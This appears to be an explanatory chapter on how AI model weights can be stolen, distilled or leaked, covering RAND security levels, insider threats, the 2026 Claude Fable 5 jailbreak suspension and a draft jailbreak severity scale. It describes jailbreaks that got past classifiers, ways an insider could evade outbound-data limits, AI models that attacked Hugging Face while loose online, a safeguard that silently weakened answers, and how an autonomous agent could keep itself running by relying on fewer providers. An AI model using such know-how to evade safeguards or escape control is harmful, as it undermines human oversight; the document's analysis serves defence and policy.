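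In 2025 Microsoft took legal action against a group it calls Storm-2139. It accused the group of using stolen customer accounts to get into AI services, bypassing the safeguards on image generation and selling the resulting access. According to Microsoft, buyers made sexual images of celebrities without their consent. Microsoft revoked the group's access and obtained a court order to seize a website important to the business. The Discord group reportedly sold nothing, and no report suggests that it removed any safeguards. But like the Discord group, Storm-2139 depended on servers it didn't own, so Microsoft could shut it out without finding every customer.

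#### Imitating a model from its answers

A developer with access to a model can also train an imitation of it through distillation, which means collecting many of the model's answers and using them as training data for a second model. The answers contain a good deal of information about how the first model solves problems, so the second can learn some of the first model's abilities with much less work than developing them from scratch.

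Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that Anthropic and OpenAI have accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling their models in breach of their terms of service. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, a White House science official, said the US government had evidence that Moonshot had improperly used American models to build Kimi K3. China has rejected claims that its developers used distillation unfairly. A joint congressional report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress in AI depends on capabilities extracted from American models.

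It is hard to say how much, because a developer that distils another company's model also does a lot of its own training. Distillation produces a new set of weights that behaves somewhat like the original on the kinds of question the developer asked, but it does not reveal the original weights. An imitation may be enough for a company that wants a competitive product, but not for someone who wants to rescue a particular AI.

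Distillation is also hard to prevent with the measures that prevent theft, because a developer can keep its weights in-house but has to send answers to paying customers. It can limit how many requests each account makes and look for suspicious patterns, but a determined company can spread its questions over many accounts. The Discord group could have saved the answers it received for distillation, but a few people building simple websites would have collected very little useful training data.

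### Five grades of attacker

To steal the weights themselves, an attacker has to reach where the developer stores them and get a very large file out. The research organisation RAND (2024) produced the most detailed public analysis of how this might happen. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists, staff of leading AI companies and two experts on insider threats. They identified 38 methods that could help an attacker reach the weights, and found evidence that attackers had already used the vast majority of them against real computer systems.

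Besides hacking, the routes to stealing a model's weights include bribery, extortion, getting an accomplice hired, breaking in physically and going through a supplier. A thief could also find another, less secure copy of the data or use access that the organisation has approved.

RAND describes five grades of attacker by their resources and capabilities, and matches each with a security level that should probably stop them. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The measures shown here are a small selection. Those for level 5 come from a later RAND study, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, which describes a purpose-built site for running AI models.

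| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers making completely untargeted attacks | More than one proof of identity at login, access logs, basic staff training |
| 2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of copies, checks on suppliers' security |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies and insiders | Approval by more than one person, restricted ways of using the weights, an insider-threat programme |
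| 4 | Most standard operations by state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data built into the hardware |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Strict separation between systems, links that carry data in only one direction |

Levels 4 and 5 differ partly in how much effort the attacker makes. An agency that can carry out more than a hundred similar operations a year is at level 4 when it conducts one of them. If it makes an AI company one of its highest priorities, it may be at level 5.

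RAND asked the experts to rate each route from 1 to 5 for each grade of attacker. A rating represents the chance that one operation could use that route successfully against an average technology company with basic security. Eight routes seemed out of reach for the first three grades but feasible for states. The experts agreed much more about ordinary hackers than about states. RAND warns that the results may underestimate what states can do, because many of their most advanced attacks never become public.

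Many attackers would find the effort worthwhile because weights are so expensive to produce. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who stole such a model would pay only to run it. RAND puts that cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or under $7 per million words.

### Where hacktivists and insiders fall

RAND grades attackers by capability rather than belief, so hacktivists don't have a grade of their own. A lone enthusiast with little skill belongs in the first grade, and a professional hacker with a cause might belong in the second. A well-organised group with several skilled members could reach the third. None of them would normally have the resources of a state.

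A cause can still make a hacktivist more dangerous than their skill suggests. Level 2 is meant to stop capable groups only when they attack at random or treat the target as a low priority. A criminal who meets resistance will often look for an easier victim, since any company's money will do, but a hacktivist who wants to free a particular AI can't switch targets, because only its developer has the weights.

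RAND places insiders in the third grade alongside major criminal gangs because defending against each takes a comparable investment, though their abilities are very different. It notes that level 2 does not cover insiders, who are one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. The experts it consulted generally agreed that companies should make a significant effort to deal with them.

Anthropic chose a slightly different set of attackers to defend against. In May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, it began applying a security standard called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). The standard aimed to protect weights from hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and most employees, as well as from state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It did not cover states that specifically target Anthropic or what the company called sophisticated insiders, including people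 with lasting access to the systems that process the weights.

This exclusion is understandable, because such people are extremely difficult to stop. But it left a standard that was meant to protect the weights from hacktivists and not from an employee who shared their beliefs and already worked with the weights.

### What is known about the companies' defences

Outsiders know little about how well AI companies protect their models' weights. The companies have good reason not to publish the details, and most of what they do publish is their own description of their work.

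According to Anthropic's August 2026 account, the company concluded in early April, around the time of the Mythos announcement, that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It considered Mythos capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and its own staff were using so many AI agents that older ways of controlling access no longer worked well. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

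Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated programs with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. It also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic that hadn't been specifically allowed. These measures are sensible and similar to ones RAND had recommended two years earlier. But Anthropic doesn't claim that they bring it to any particular RAND security level, and an outsider couldn't check such a claim from the post.

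The Discord group reached the model through a contractor's environment and may never have come near the systems that store its weights, so the group's success is not good evidence about how well Anthropic protects them. It does suggest that Anthropic's control over its suppliers was weak. Fortune had also learned of Mythos before the announcement because Anthropic had left details about it in a publicly accessible database. Neither mistake exposed the weights, but a company that makes such mistakes may also make them in protecting its weights, where the consequences would be worse.

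At the end of September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to Alper, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile parties to get at the companies' model weights, and for details of their security measures against such attempts. He warned that theft by China could wipe out the American lead in AI, and that theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger humanity.

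The companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment from Reuters, which first reported the letters, and no replies to Khanna seem to be public. His questions were good ones, because the *International AI Safety Report*'s finding that there had been no confirmed theft up to December 2025 is less reassuring if companies don't have to disclose attempts and a careful thief might leave no trace.

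A company's answers would also be more useful if somebody checked them. In a later report on security practices, RAND looked at how governments enforce security in the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries. It found that successful systems need capable institutions, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance and a means of enforcement. Khanna's letters could at best supply information, because one member of Congress can't verify or enforce anything by letter.

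### Why an insider with a cause is hard to stop

Many defences work by distinguishing authorised people from everyone else, so passwords, guarded doors and software updates do little against an employee who is supposed to be inside. RAND therefore recommends that, from level 3 upwards, a company assume an attacker already has some access the company doesn't expect. This also helps against outsiders, since a hacker who takes over an employee's laptop looks much like the employee.

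A company can look for employees with large debts or unexplained wealth, but an insider who wants to free an AI out of conviction may have neither. Higher pay won't remove that motive. The threat of punishment may also deter such insiders less, because people who act on principle are sometimes willing to lose their jobs or go to prison. Lemoine expected to lose his job and went ahead under his own name.

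People who believe the weights should be free also have no reason to keep them secret, and can publish them within minutes of getting them out. A spy would keep the weights secret, which gives investigators some time to notice the theft and perhaps recover the copy. Once the weights are public, it hardly matters how quickly investigators use watermarks or access logs to identify the culprit, so the company has to prevent the copying.

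Someone who would steal weights out of conviction may be easier to notice beforehand than a spy. Lemoine argued his case to a vice president before he went to the press, and people who feel strongly about AI rights or open access often say so. But most of them would never steal anything. A company that treated every critic as a suspect would discourage its staff from raising legitimate concerns, and might persuade a few of them that lawful protest was hopeless.

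### Defences that work on authorised people

The best defences against insiders restrict what anyone can do with the weights, whatever they believe.

#### Fewer copies and fewer people

A developer has to guard every copy of a model's weights. RAND recommends keeping the weights on a small number of controlled systems and recording every copy on the company's network. This is hard because a developer uses the weights for training, research, internal work and serving customers. Some developers also let customers run the model on their own premises, and Mistral lost control of Miqu through a customer's copy.

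Giving fewer people access also helps. Suppose that each authorised person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying to take the weights in a given year, independently of the others. With 2,000 such people, the chance that at least one tries is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 per cent. With 20 people it is about 2 per cent. The real probabilities are unknown, but the calculation shows why careful hiring can't fully compensate for giving access to thousands of people.

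Most researchers and engineers only need to run the model, test it or train it further, which they can do through software that doesn't let them copy the weights. RAND recommends keeping this software simple so that it has fewer exploitable faults. At level 4, RAND also recommends confidential computing, which runs the model in a sealed environment like TEE_HEE's.

#### Approval by two people

A company can require a second person to approve any sensitive operation on the weights. Anthropic's ASL-3 measures included this, and RAND recommends approval by several people from level 3 up. The requirement is well suited to stopping an insider with unusual convictions, who will often be acting alone.

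Requiring a second person's approval works less well if the insider can choose the approver. If 1 per cent of authorised staff would help to release a model, the chance that two people picked at random would both do so is only about 1 in 10,000. But an employee who could pick a friend with the same views might easily get approval. The company should therefore assign the second person itself. That person also has to examine each request properly, since someone who approves dozens a day may stop reading them.

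#### Limits on outgoing data

The size of the weights helps the defender. RAND notes that leading models take up terabytes of storage, while their answers are tiny in comparison. A company can therefore limit the flow of data out of the system without interfering much with normal use.

Suppose the weights take up two terabytes. Over a fast office connection carrying 125 megabytes a second, an insider could copy them in about four and a half hours. If the company limited the connection to one megabyte a second, copying them would take 23 days, which gives monitoring staff much longer to notice. A thousand-word answer takes up about six kilobytes, so the slower connection could still carry more than 160 such answers every second.

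An insider could copy the weights faster by compressing them first, as someone had done with the leaked copy of Miqu. If compression reduced the file to a quarter of its size, copying it would take about six days. Someone with access to several servers could also take a different part from each. A limit therefore works best together with monitoring that adds up the traffic from all the servers. The limit should also be built into the hardware, as RAND recommends at level 4, because an administrator might be able to switch off a software limit.

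Limits on a network connection don't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a storage drive, and two terabytes fit on a pocket-sized one. RAND therefore also recommends searching the premises for unauthorised devices at level 3 and prohibiting devices near the storage system at level 4.

#### What these measures cost

All these restrictions slow work down. A researcher who must wait for a colleague's approval will run fewer experiments, and one who can't look at the weights directly may miss something important about how the model works, including how to make it safer. The secure data centre RAND designed for level 5 would have limited connectivity and fixed software, which would be awkward for a company that updates its products every few weeks. Competition therefore gives companies a reason to put off the strictest measures.

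The restrictions also leave some valuable information exposed. RAND points out in a follow-up to its 2024 report that the know-how behind a model is far harder to contain than the weights, because it is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. An employee who believes in free information could publish a training method without copying any weights, and no limit on outgoing data would prevent it. But someone who wanted to free a particular model would still need its weights.

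## The suspension of Claude Fable 5, June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and shut it off three days later, because the US government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past some of the model's safeguards. Nobody had copied the model's weights, and a jailbreak of a closed model is normally the easiest kind of unlocking to reverse. This one nevertheless led to the first use of export controls to restrict an AI model, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS.

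### From launch to return

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic built Fable 5 for the general public and gave Mythos 5 only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, the programme through which it had earlier shared Mythos Preview.

- **9 June:** Anthropic releases both models.
- **10 June:** Pliny the Liberator publicly claims to have jailbroken Fable 5.
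- **11 June:** Amazon calls administration officials about its researchers' findings.
- **12 June:** The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic cuts off all users.
- **26 June:** The government lets Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations.
- **30 June:** The government lifts the controls.
- **1 July:** Fable 5 returns worldwide.

The administration and Anthropic describe 12 June differently. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the administration spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. Anthropic says the formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Willison (2026) was running a script that messaged Fable 5 about once a minute.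 He got his last reply just before 9:58 p.m. Eastern time and an error at 9:59.

The directive barred foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it removed both models for everyone. A nationality rule is an odd response to a jailbreak, since it would have left an American criminal with access. Officials reportedly saw it as the fastest way to limit misuse, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and release the model again.

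Rumours spread during the suspension. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) reported that software developers had regained access on 19 June, then withdrew the article because Anthropic's status page still listed the model as suspended. Posts claiming that Anthropic later withdrew Fable 5 a second time are unconfirmed. Someone reportedly put a fake listing for the model on the Pirate Bay, a torrent site, which looks like mischief. A genuine copy would have meant that the weights had leaked, and there is no sign that they had.

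### What the safeguards block

Fable 5's main protection against misuse for hacking is a set of classifiers. Anthropic sorts requests about computer security into four categories. "Dual use" means that the answer is useful to both attackers and defenders.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, spreading malware | Block |
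| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share |
| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates, analysing logs | Allow, apart from mistakes |

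A classifier can't sort requests perfectly, so Anthropic sets it to block some that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. A wider margin blocks more of the dangerous requests but also more of the harmless ones. Fable 5 launched with a much wider margin than any earlier Claude model.

Because harmful requests are rare, a classifier can block many more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose one in 1,000 security requests is harmful, and a classifier blocks 99 per cent of the harmful requests and 5 per cent of the others. Out of 100,000 requests, it would block 99 of the 100 harmful ones and 4,995 harmless ones, or about 50 harmless requests for each harmful one.

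Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes minor jailbreaks from narrow harmful and universal ones. A minor jailbreak gets the model to do something that falls inside the safety margin and is probably harmless. Anthropic expects people to keep finding minor and narrow harmful jailbreaks.

It therefore also looks for patterns of misuse afterwards, and it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to make this possible. It says keeping the data has reduced its customers' goodwill.

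Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private firms spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. According to Anthropic, nobody found a universal jailbreak. However, CNAS, citing Fable 5's documentation, reports that the UK institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days. CNAS doesn't call this jailbreak universal, so its report is compatible with Anthropic's statement, but the report suggests that expert attackers made faster progress than Anthropic's summary implies. In April, the same institute had found a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours.

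One of Fable 5's safeguards limited its help with requests about developing advanced language models, and at first the model did not tell users when this happened. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. The company soon apologised and made the limits visible, according to Fortune (2026). A user who receives a deliberately weakened answer may not know that anything is wrong, and so may not rephrase the request or try another model as they could after an open refusal.

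### Pliny's claim and Amazon's report

Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic disputed Pliny's claim, saying the demonstration did not get past its classifiers. Both sides could be partly right, since someone might get the model to break a rule it learned in training without obtaining anything the classifiers are meant to block. Anthropic also doesn't consider it a security risk if someone gets the model to reveal its system prompt, which is one of Pliny's specialities.

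Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, treated the bypass as fact. One of his readers doubted that it meant much, because Pliny seemed to have needed all his tricks and a level of experience that hardly anyone else has. The difficulty of finding a jailbreak is less reassuring when its inventor publishes it for others to copy.

Pliny's post does not seem to have caused the suspension. Anthropic says the directive came after the government learned of the Amazon report. Axios's sources also trace it to Amazon, and add that at least five other companies called officials on 11 and 12 June. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* says that Amazon had reportedly shared its findings with Anthropic first, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with officials about advanced models in general.

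Amazon's motive is unclear. It is a major investor in Anthropic and offers Claude models through its cloud business, so it stood to lose from a suspension. This makes it less likely that Amazon simply wanted to hurt a competitor. A spokesperson said only that governments often ask Amazon for advice on security risks and that the company doesn't discuss the details.

The most detailed public description of the report comes from Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and has spent years designing programmes for reporting software flaws. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers gave three Anthropic models open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request to review the code for security problems, but complied when the researchers made a request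 of the kind defenders make every day. The researchers then took several steps by hand to turn its output into scripts for testing whether a repair had worked.

Moussouris concludes that this was not a bypass. Anthropic calls it a minor one and says that in one case the model wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. These descriptions may refer to the same thing. A script that tests a repair often has to try the attack the repair should prevent, so defenders and attackers could describe the same script differently, as a test or as an exploit.

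When Moussouris wrote about the report, she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it, and Anthropic had chosen to show it to her. She is well qualified to judge it, and she later criticised Anthropic too, but readers could not check her summary against the original.

### Tests on weaker models and a new classifier

Anthropic checked whether Fable 5 had given the researchers anything they couldn't have got elsewhere. It found that many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also asked eight models for the one demonstration of an exploit, and all of them could produce it, even Claude Haiku 4.5.

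This is good evidence that the results in the report were not dangerous, although Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a strong interest in restoring its product. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because an experiment on known and planted flaws can show that a request gets past the classifier, but not whether the same approach would help someone find obscure flaws that only a model as capable as Mythos can find. A tester would have to try the technique on much harder code to find out. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it doesn't describe such a test.

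Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The figure covers only that technique. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. Tom's Hardware points out that Fable 5 can still identify the vulnerabilities, and that the filter only detects and redirects the request.

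The change may have made almost no difference to an attacker, because Anthropic's tests had shown that Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. It more clearly inconvenienced other users, since Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine programming. Users had already complained that the model was too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

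Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that they agreed both were "extraordinarily strong". Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* also relies on Anthropic for this verdict. If CAISI thought the old safeguards were that strong, it is harder to see why the government needed to remove the model from the market while Anthropic improved them.

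### Critics of the government and of Anthropic

Anthropic objected that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It argued that the same standard, applied to every company, would stop nearly all new releases, because every model has jailbreaks of this kind. It supported a government power to block unsafe releases in principle, but wanted Congress to set out that power in law, with a fair and open procedure.

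Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the administration to "Free Fable". According to CyberScoop, Senator Mark Warner pointed out that the administration had been willing to weaken other export controls and was openly hostile to Anthropic. He asked whether national security was the real reason for the suspension. His suspicion was reasonable, since the Pentagon had recently named Anthropic a supply-chain risk. But the calls from Amazon and the other companies suggest that officials had real cause for concern, even if they overreacted.

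A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness". The source said the company could have avoided the suspension by fixing the fault or pausing access instead of dismissing the fault as an isolated problem. Another official said the administration was not worried about other companies' models because none had reached the level of Mythos, and that any model that did would have to go through the administration first. Someone else familiar with the matter called this "a de-facto licensing regime".

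The official's argument deserves more weight than Anthropic's comparison with weaker models suggests. A hole in the safeguards of an unusually capable model might lead to something worse than what the first person to find it demonstrated. Officials had to decide within a day or so whether to wait for evidence. But they also cut defenders off from Mythos 5. Anthropic had already vetted that model's users, so cutting them off would be hard to justify without some evidence that they were a risk.

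Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff to help with testing. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result "a fragile truce".

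Moussouris was unhappy with both sides. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that the new classifier gets in the way of everyday software repair, and that most organisations will never qualify for the less restricted Mythos 5. She also cites a question about bees passing gas that set off the biological weapons filter. She expects other American companies to adopt similarly sensitive filters to avoid export controls, while attackers turn to foreign and open-weight models.

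Moussouris's argument is strongest for flaws that many models can find, because blocking one model protects nobody. It is weaker for the flaws that are hardest to find. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model, and if that is true, an attacker can't get the same help elsewhere. She expects other models to catch up within months, but defenders could use those months to repair the flaws Mythos 5 finds.

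### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The government and Anthropic had no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. In July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Other tools can do the same | It speeds up even experts in hacking, with severe consequences |
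| Breadth | For how many hacking tasks does it work? | One vulnerability | Many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill with language models does an attack take? | Skilled prompting and many attempts | One or two attempts |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker learn the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted person keeps it secret | It is public, or easy enough to work out |

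The sum of the four scores determines a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Without this rule, a well-known and effortless trick that told people nothing new could get a high rating from its scores on the other three axes. If the gain is above zero, the provisional level depends on the sum of all four scores.

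Assessors may raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak exposed a serious new flaw in widely used software, if the developer had no quick way to fix it, or if the jailbreak became more dangerous when combined with another.

Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports Anthropic's examples from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4. A jailbreak that produces a harmless example of a database attack, like those in common tutorials, is rated CJS-0.

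### Log4Shell and the Amazon finding

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used logging software. In its example, someone jailbreaks a model that month and gets it to find the flaw. Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found it then, so the capability gain is large and the assessor goes on to score the other three axes. If someone did the same thing today, the gain would be zero, because the flaw is well known and every security scanner detects it. The scoring would stop at CJS-0.

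Under the same rule, the Amazon finding also rates CJS-0, though this is an inference from Anthropic's published rule and test results, not an official rating. If weaker models could find every flaw in the report and produce the one demonstration, the capability gain was zero, and no other factor, including discoverability, affects the rating. The technique might otherwise get full marks for discoverability, because a programmer could easily make the same request without trying to jailbreak anything.

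The result depends on whether Anthropic's tests measured the right thing. If an independent tester found that the technique also uncovered flaws no other available model could find, the gain would be above zero, and the ease of making the request would then make the score much worse. The government and Anthropic could still have disagreed about the score, but they would have known which experiment to run.

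Anthropic also drafted the rule just after losing a product for more than two weeks over a finding that would score zero under that rule. The rule is still sensible, because it measures marginal risk. But its baseline moves, a weakness that OpenAI's researchers noticed in judging open-weight releases. Each time another company releases a capable model with poor safeguards, a jailbreak of Fable 5 adds less to what attackers can already do and so scores lower, even as the total danger increases.

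Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* raises two further problems. The first is that companies would grade jailbreaks of their own models. Its preferred grader is an independent body such as OWASP, a software security non-profit that is already drafting a broader scoring system for AI. (Theピece's author is a founding member of that project.) The second is that the scale doesn't account for where the model is running. The same jailbreak matters far more in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot.

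CNAS proposes that the government assess jailbreaks on four different axes: how many kinds of request a jailbreak works on, how dangerous the resulting content is, how many people can obtain the technique, and whether it works in a single exchange, a conversation or a long task by an agent. The last has no direct equivalent in Anthropic's scale. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on other companies' models before anyone decides on a response. Such a test could have answered Anthropic's main objection before the suspension instead of after it.

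In late November 2026, Anthropic's page still described the scale as an early draft. The scale covers only computer security, so it would not have applied to the weapons instructions that Mindgard got from Kimi 2.6 that September. A government also could not have withdrawn Kimi 2.6, because people already had their own copies.

### Whether motive should affect the score

Neither Anthropic's scale nor CNAS's takes account of why someone jailbroke a model, which is right for measuring severity. A technique that helps attackers break into hospitals is equally dangerous whether its inventor was curious, angry or hoping to protect them, since anyone who learns it can use it. Motives are also hard to verify, especially when the person is anonymous, and a scale that gave credit for good intentions would encourage people to claim them.

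Anthropic's scale takes some account of conduct. A jailbreak that a trusted person keeps secret gets zero for discoverability, while one that is already public gets full marks. If Pliny and a company's researchers found the same jailbreak, and he posted it while they reported it privately, his would score higher because of what each of them did with it, which an assessor can check.

Motive matters more in deciding how to treat the person. A developer might reasonably pay a researcher who reports a jailbreak, warn a hobbyist who posts it for fun and ban someone who uses it to attack a company, even if all three found the same CJS-3 jailbreak. Motive can also help predict what happens next. Someone who believes all information should be free may publish a technique that is still secret, and the discoverability score would rise only after they published it.

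## How unlocking, theft and open release compare

The ways of unlocking or releasing an AI system differ mainly in who ends up with a copy of the weights, and most of their other differences follow from this. Anthropic could shut off Fable 5 within hours because the model ran only on servers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. Meta could not do that with LLaMA once strangers had downloaded the weights.

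| Act | Access needed | What it provides | People reached | Can anyone reverse it? | Who can detect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking a closed model | An ordinary account | Answers, and a technique that works until the developer blocks it | One person, or everyone who reads a published technique | Largely. The developer can block the technique but can't take back answers | The developer, from its records |
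| Stolen access | Someone else's account, or a way into a supplier's system | Use of the model on its existing servers | Usually a small group, sometimes paying customers | Largely. The developer can cut off access but can't take back answers | The developer, or the company whose account it is |
| Leaked or stolen weights | Permission to hold the weights, or the skill to break in | A complete copy without filters or account controls | A few people if the thief keeps it secret, anyone if not | Only while there are few copies and the authorities can find them | The developer may notice the copying but can't see later use |
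| Open release | The developer's own decision | A copy that anyone can run and alter | Anyone with enough hardware, and their customers | No | Everyone sees the release, but hardly anyone sees later use |
| Uncontrolled agent | A model, money and computing power | A program that acts without supervision | Whoever the agent deals with | Yes, while someone else controls its model, servers or money | Companies that serve the agent, and people it affects |

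Jailbreaking and stolen access both leave the model on the same servers, so the developer keeps its records and can respond. But the developer may still fail to notice the misuse. The Discord group used Mythos Preview for two weeks before Bloomberg's source revealed it. The Center for AI Safety reports that the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were loose on the internet for several days before OpenAI noticed.

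A leak and an open release can look almost identical to someone downloading the files. Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model as a torrent, which is also how LLaMA leaked. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy agency, gives this example in a 2024 report and notes that torrents make it hard for any one party to control the files.

The developer's consent still makes a practical difference. A developer that plans to publish a model can test it first, filter dangerous material out of its training data and choose when to release it. A leaker may publish a model that nobody has prepared for release. But an open release will probably reach more people, because companies can lawfully build products on the model and rent it out to customers who don't own the hardware to run it.

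Nobody can watch everything people do with published weights, but the use of large models is somewhat easier to control. NTIA points out that people are more likely to run large or heavily used models in commercial data centres, where legal measures such as takedown requests have more effect. A hobbyist running a small model at home is much harder to reach, though a small model can usually do less harm.

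### When any one person can act alone

If each of many people can take a step alone, whether it happens depends on the person with the most favourable opinion of it, who has probably overestimated its value. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, illustrate this problem with Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two European rabbits into Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done this but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

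The problem arises even if everyone means well. Suppose publishing a model's weights would do more harm than good, and each person who could publish them has a chance *p* of wrongly believing the opposite. If *n* people judge independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, a single person has about a 16 per cent chance of misjudging a harmful act, and with four people the chance that at least one misjudges it is about 50 per cent.

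The same formula applies if *p* is the chance that a person releases the model for any reason, good or bad. If *p* is 0.1 per cent a year, the chance that at least one person in a group of 50 releases the model within a year is 4.9 per cent. In a group of 500 it is 39.4 per cent. If the 500 keep their access for five years, it rises to about 92 per cent, although each of them is still very unlikely to release it.

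If the release takes two willing people, the yearly chance that the group of 500 contains at least two is about 9.0 per cent. The chance of a release is probably lower, because the two would also have to find each other, and an employee looking for an accomplice may approach someone who reports them.

These figures assume that people decide independently, which colleagues rarely do. They read the same news, argue with each other, and may have joined the company for similar reasons. Suppose that in nine years out of ten nobody would release the model, but in the tenth a controversy, such as a plan to delete it, raises each person's chance of doing so to 1 per cent. Each person's average chance is still 0.1 per cent a year. With 500 people, the average yearly chance of at least one willing person falls to 9.9 per cent, because willing people appear only in years with a controversy. But the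 chance of at least two is 9.6 per cent, almost as high. A rule that requires two people would therefore hardly help, unless the company chose the second person from outside the dispute.

Discussion can also reduce the risk, since colleagues may talk someone out of a reckless idea.

Bostrom and colleagues point out that one party can sometimes block what all the others want, and the same formula applies. An agent that relies on five companies will stop if any one of them cuts it off. If each has a 20 per cent chance of doing so, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is about 67 per cent. A maker who wants the agent to survive therefore has good reason to make it rely on fewer companies.

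#### What a well-meaning person should do

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should be less willing to act alone. They suggest several ways to go about it:

- People can share their information and reasoning, although this may not produce agreement and could itself spread something dangerous.
- Each person can demand stronger evidence before acting, by asking what the act would be worth if everyone else had looked at it and decided against it.
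- Each person can keep their own opinion but defer to a law, an institution or a majority vote. If a vote is impossible, they can imagine how it would go.

The LLaMA leaker could have followed this advice without consulting anyone. The other people with access had apparently chosen not to publish the weights, which was some evidence that publishing them was a mistake. That evidence wasn't conclusive, since many of them may never have considered publishing or may only have feared losing their access.

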